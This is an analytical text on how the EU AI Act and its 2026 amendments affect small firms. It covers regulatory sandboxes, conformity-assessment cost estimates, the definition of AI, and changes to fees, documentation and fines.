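The new dates leave little time. A firm that applies on 2 August 2027 may wait until early November for a decision, and the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems take effect on 2 December. The firm would have about a month to agree a plan, test its product and act on the results. Makers of regulated products have eight months longer, because their rules take effect on 2 August 2028.

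The amending law also permits the AI Office to set up an EU-level sandbox, with priority for SMEs. The Commission's proposal had foreseen one from 2028, according to the law firm CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but the adopted text neither requires one nor gives a date. Few small firms would qualify, because the sandbox is only for systems that the AI Office supervises. These are mainly systems whose provider, or another company in its group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms. A start-up that builds on another company's model would normally have to use a national sandbox.

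Common rules are meant to prevent large differences between countries, similar to the minimum standards the Alliance wanted in 2022. The European Commission has drafted an implementing regulation on setting up, running and supervising sandboxes. The 2026 law has since required that regulation to cover governance as well, including the role of data protection authorities. In *AI Act compliance made easier*, the Alliance invited small firms to help shape the sandboxes through EUSAiR, a project that brings developers together with national authorities and test facilities.

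Sandboxes could help SMEs, which have little legal expertise of their own, but it is uncertain whether they will. Answering for the Commission in *Parliamentary question*, Virkkunen (2025) described faster market access for SMEs as a key aim. Virkkunen also noted that more than 150 European Digital Innovation Hubs, which advise businesses on technology, had delivered over 20,000 services to SMEs. Public advice can therefore reach many firms, but a sandbox will probably serve far fewer because each project needs an individual plan and close supervision.

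*Regulatory sandboxes under the draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Pošćić and Martinović, 2022) used the example of financial technology, where sandboxes already existed, to assess their effect on SMEs. It noted that the proposal had met with both excitement and criticism. *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) identified three challenges: the capacity of member states, coordination, and whether providers will find sandboxes attractive. The last is a serious problem for small firms, which would have to show an unfinished product to an authority with enforcement powers and would receive a helpful report but no certificate. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act and regulatory sandboxes* also warned that firms could misuse sandboxes.

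Better evidence will take time, because authorities only have to start publishing annual reports on a sandbox one year after it opens. If a sandbox opens on the last permitted day, its first report is due in August 2028, eight months after stand-alone high-risk systems have to comply.

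## The cost of conformity assessment and which firms must bear it

A firm that leaves a sandbox with a good report must still pass the conformity assessment before it can sell a high-risk system. SBS and the Alliance feared in 2021 that the assessment would cost far more than the Commission expected. They misread some of the Commission's figures, but they were right that a firm starting from nothing could pay many times as much. The largest cost is the quality management system, which a firm needs whether it assesses itself or hires an outside body.

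### Self-assessment and outside assessment

In a self-assessment, the provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, that its technical documentation shows the product does too, and that it designed and monitors the product as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, the label for products that meet EU rules. Nobody outside the firm reviews the work before the sale, although the authorities can ask for the documents later.

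In an outside assessment, a notified body audits the quality management system, reviews the documentation and may test the product. If satisfied, it issues a certificate and returns for regular audits. The firm must repeat the assessment after a substantial change to the system, whether it used a notified body or assessed itself.

A company that sells a stand-alone system, such as software for ranking job applicants, would usually assess its own product. The Commission's October 2021 slides for the Council list one exception, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. The maker of a medical device that contains AI would normally deal with its usual notified body.

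The assessment "with a public body" that the European DIGITAL SME Alliance described in October 2021 applies only in narrow cases, such as some biometric systems for police or immigration authorities.

### What the €6,000 to €7,000 covered

Small Business Standards wrote in August 2021 that the Commission had estimated the cost of conformity assessment and certification at €5,000 to €7,000. It argued that this covered only the auditor's fee, and that consultants and staff time would multiply the cost "with a substantial factor".

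The Commission had no such estimate. A cost table in the European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* gives €6,000 to €7,000 per system for meeting the requirements. It lists verification separately, at €3,000 to €7,500 for an outside review of one product's documents and €1,000 to €2,000 a day for an audit of the quality management system. SBS seems to have merged the two entries. In May, the Alliance had correctly reported the €6,000 to €7,000 as a compliance cost.

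The Commission started with a compliance cost of about €29,300 for a system that costs €170,000 to develop. It subtracted €10,700 for accuracy and robustness, since a competent firm tests its product anyway, and €7,800 for human oversight, which the customer pays for. It then reduced the remaining €10,800 by roughly a third or more to account for other work that firms would do without the law.

The figure therefore included staff time, contrary to what SBS claimed, but at a low rate. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), the source of the Commission's numbers, valued it at €32 an hour. Most of the experts at the study's workshop thought this too low for AI specialists. SBS was right about consultants, because the study left out legal advice, which small firms more often have to buy. It also left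 out the income a firm loses while it waits for a certificate.

The most important omission was the cost of setting up a quality management system. The Commission assumed that firms facing an outside assessment already had one. The Act also requires one from firms that assess themselves, and many small software companies have never needed one.

### The cost of quality management

Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of conformity assessment for a firm with 100 employees that brings one product to market, using figures from Koen Cobbaert, a specialist in health software at Philips. A firm with no quality management system would pay between €193,000 and €330,050 to set one up and get the product assessed, then €71,400 a year, mostly for one full-time employee. A firm that only had to upgrade its existing system would pay €117,750 to €174,800 at first and the same yearly amount.

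These figures come from one expert's experience with medical devices, where outside audits are normal. Six of the eleven workshop participants who answered a survey considered them the most realistic estimates. A firm that assesses itself would not need the outside audits and review, which make up about a third of the initial cost, leaving roughly €125,000 to €225,000. That is still about twenty to thirty times the Commission's estimate for a single system, although the firm can reuse the quality system for later products.

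The study also estimates costs for smaller firms, using a formula that treats part of the cost as fixed and the rest as proportional to staff numbers. A firm with 50 employees would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year, including upkeep. A firm with ten would pay about €177,000 to €252,000. That is around €18,000 to €25,000 per employee, compared with €2,600 to €4,000 in a firm of 100. The result depends heavily on the assumption that even a ten-person firm needs a full-time compliance officer.

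Some firms told the researchers that they might avoid regulated AI altogether, which supports the fear that small firms would leave the market. The researchers still expected a moderate effect on SMEs' survival, because the duties would cover only high-risk systems. They assumed that 10% of all AI systems were high-risk, which is within the Commission's range of 5% to 15%.

The Centre for Data Innovation, a think tank, overstated the costs when it claimed that the Act would add 17% to all AI spending and cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS, the research institute that led the study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems in firms that did not already meet any of the requirements.

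CEPS was less convincing on a third claim, that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one product. It objected that the think tank making the claim had probably added a year's upkeep to the set-up cost. But the study itself adds the two, giving a first-year total of €264,400 to €401,450 for a firm with 100 employees. CEPS's better objection was that this total applies only to a firm with no quality management system, and that later products cost less.

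### One firm, four estimates

*The AI Act*, a 2022 paper by Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues from the Italian consultancy Intellera, estimates the cost for a typical small AI provider. Its model firm has 150 employees, revenue of €23.2 million and a research and development (R&D) budget of about €3.45 million. The paper uses four methods, which gave very different results.

| Method | Calculation | Yearly cost | Share of revenue |
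|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Revenue | Revenue ÷ €170,000 × €29,277, plus one assessment at €16,800 | About €4.0 million | 17.3% |
| 2. R&D | R&D budget ÷ €170,000 × €29,277, plus one assessment | €611,000 | 2.7% |
| 3. Activities | €146,400 for software and quality management, 4% of R&D, plus one assessment | €301,200 | 1.3% |
| 3b. Activities with public help | As above, with public advice centres taking on part of the work | €229,444 | 1.0% |

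The first method treats all revenue as if it came from building AI systems, including income from customer service and consulting, which create little compliance work. The firm therefore appears to develop about 136 systems a year. Using the R&D budget instead reduces the number to about 20.

Both methods still count every system as high-risk but include the cost of only one assessment. If the firm had two high-risk systems, close to the 10% that CEPS assumed, and paid to have each one assessed, the total would be about €92,000 at the same unit costs.

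The third method is closer to how a firm spends money, but it leaves out the one-off cost of setting up the systems. It also counts €71,400 as a software fee for quality management, although in the original study this was the cost of an employee and a yearly audit. The 4% is the midpoint of an assumed range of 2% to 6%, and using either end changes the result by €69,000. That is almost as much as the saving in the last method, which shifts the cost to publicly funded European Digital Innovation Hubs. None of the four methods includes the cost of the risk management system that the Act requires.

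Pellegrino and colleagues tested their approach with several SMEs, but their model shows little about a ten-person firm. With the same revenue and R&D per employee as the larger firm in the model, such a firm would have revenue of about €1.5 million. If it paid the same software and assessment charges, its bill would be around €172,500, or 11% of revenue. It might need only cheaper software, or none, but the paper gives prices only for the larger firm.

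The Alliance published a summary of the results as a guest post (Pellegrino, *The AI Act*) and noted that the opinions were not necessarily its own, so the results are not the Alliance's estimate.

### Old statistical models and the definition of AI

How many firms face these costs depends partly on what counts as AI. The proposal covered any software developed with a technique listed in its Annex I, including "statistical approaches" and "search and optimization methods". Banks have used such methods for decades to decide who gets a loan. Small Business Standards warned that firms would have to certify thousands of systems already in use. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *The AI Act & SMEs* includes a fact sheet in which the Alliance's experts also called the definition too broad. The Alliance added that such optimisation methods "cannot be considered AI".

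The Alliance's warning was partly right. A simple statistical model for credit scoring would have been high-risk because it used a listed technique for a listed purpose. But meeting the definition of AI did not by itself make a system high-risk. The Alliance's other example, insurance, was not on the proposal's list of high-risk uses, although the Council later added it. The proposal also exempted most systems already on the market unless their design or purpose changed significantly, so it would not have required mass recertification.

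SBS's own argument also weakens the case for exempting older methods. SBS noted that AI-based and statistical scoring models do not differ technologically, and suggested regulating applications instead of algorithms. On that principle, a simple formula that wrongly refuses people loans needs the same checks as a complex one.

### What the legislators changed

The table compares the texts on the points SBS and the Alliance raised. The last row gives the maximum fine for an SME that breaks most of the rules on high-risk systems.

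| Subject | Commission proposal, April 2021 | Council general approach, December 2022 | Parliament position, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI (Article 3) | Software using a listed technique | Machine learning or logic-based systems; list removed | Machine-based systems with some autonomy; list removed | Systems with some autonomy that infer outputs from inputs |
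| Listed high-risk uses (Article 6, Annex III) | Always high-risk | Exempt if the output is purely accessory to a decision | High-risk only if there is a significant risk of harm | Exempt if there is no significant risk, but never if the system profiles people |
| Data (Article 10) | Free of errors and complete | The same, "to the best extent possible" | Vetted for errors and as complete as possible | Free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible" |
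| Assessment fees (Article 55, now 62) | Lower for micro and small firms | Lower for SMEs | Lower for SMEs | Lower for SMEs |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Same for all | SMEs may use equivalent documents | SMEs may use equivalent documents | SMEs may use a simplified version |
| Quality management (Article 17, now also 63) | Scaled to size | Microenterprises exempt | Scaled to size | Scaled to size; simplified for microenterprises |
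| Maximum fine (Article 71, now 99) | €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher | 2% of turnover | €10 million or 2%, whichever is higher | €15 million or 3%, whichever is lower |

The narrower definition of an AI system matches a request in both 2021 documents, but the legislators took the final wording largely from the OECD. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. Non-binding Commission guidelines from February 2025 also exclude some basic statistical methods, but a lender that trains a simple scoring model on its customers' records may still be unsure whether the model counts as an AI system.

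SBS had complained that the high-risk list included systems with no direct effect on the public. Under Article 6, a tool that only sorts incoming job applications into folders can now be exempt from the high-risk rules, provided it does not profile the applicants. The provider must document why the tool is exempt and register it. Credit scoring stays on the list because it profiles people. The proposal had exempted credit scoring systems that micro and small providers built for their own use, but the final Act removes that exemption, which disadvantages small firms.

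The *data* rule, which SBS had called "unrealistic", now requires a reasonable effort instead of perfection.

The proposal already included lower assessment fees for micro and small firms, so these cannot have resulted from the 2021 feedback by SBS or the Alliance. The legislators later extended them to all SMEs. According to the European Commission's text of Article 62, fees must be reduced in proportion to a firm's size, market size and "other relevant indicators", but the article gives no percentage. Firms that assess themselves pay no fee, so the reduction does not help them. On estimates by Renda and colleagues, halving the outside body's charges would cut the initial cost for a firm with no quality management system by only about a sixth. In October 2021 the Alliance proposed an alternative, financial support for firms going through an assessment, but the Act did not make this a right.

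Simplified documentation could help more firms, because firms that assess themselves also need documentation. The Commission must draw up a simplified form, and notified bodies must accept it.

The change to fines is the clearest gain for small firms. For Intellera's model firm, the maximum fine for most breaches of the high-risk rules falls from €20 million under the proposal to €696,000. The Council's version would have set it at €464,000. SBS had asked for proportionate fines, and a French presidency draft had halved the highest percentage for SMEs before the Alliance's open letter of October 2022.

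### The case against lighter duties

The Commission rejected a general exemption for small firms because software spreads easily. A company with ten employees can sell a hiring tool to hundreds of employers, and a biased tool will reject the same applicants whatever the size of its maker. The Irish government's SME test of February 2025 repeated this argument and added that exempting SMEs could undermine trust in AI. A loss of trust would hurt small firms most, because they cannot rely on a well-known brand.

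The legislators mostly followed this reasoning. They reduced paperwork, fees and fines for SMEs but kept the same requirements for data, human oversight and accuracy. Under Article 63, a simplified quality management system does not release a firm from its other duties. The Council's full exemption for microenterprises would have gone further by removing the check on how a very small firm designs and tests its product.

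SBS also argued that small firms could not pass the costs on to customers, who would choose cheaper products in a global market. This is less persuasive for sales within the EU, where foreign providers must meet the same requirements. But a large competitor can spread its costs over more products and customers, so the same requirements still burden a small firm more.

### The 2026 amendments and the newer evidence

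In the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council acknowledged that the burden had become "heavier than expected", but gave no figure. *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), by the technology industry association ACT, put the cost for one high-risk product in the hundreds of thousands of euros and argued that postponing the rules does not change it. The figure repeats earlier estimates. Measured costs will not be available until firms start carrying out assessments under the Act.

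ACT's point holds for the delay, but other parts of the amending law could lower the cost. Extending simplified quality management to all SMEs probably matters most, since quality management was the largest cost in the 2021 study. How much a firm will save depends on which elements it can simplify. Small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million, now also get simplified documentation and quality management scaled to their size.

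The law also narrows the meaning of "safety component". AI that only improves a machine's performance or assists its user no longer counts, so fewer products will be high-risk. The law clarifies that a high-risk AI component does not automatically mean the whole product needs an outside assessment. Manufacturers can still rely on harmonised standards instead where product law allows it.

Several changes address SBS's complaint about duplicate certification. A manufacturer can use one quality management system for both the AI Act and product law. The AI Act now refers to an existing rule under which a product that meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. For machinery, *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the legislators moved to rules under machinery law to avoid overlaps. Machine makers will still face equivalent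 AI requirements, but under one law instead of two.

Firms that need an outside assessment may have trouble finding a body to do it. ACT warned in August 2026 that too few bodies had been designated. The amending law lets bodies already approved under product law assess AI systems for 18 months, under certain conditions. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for regulated products take effect, so it mainly helps firms that seek an assessment early.
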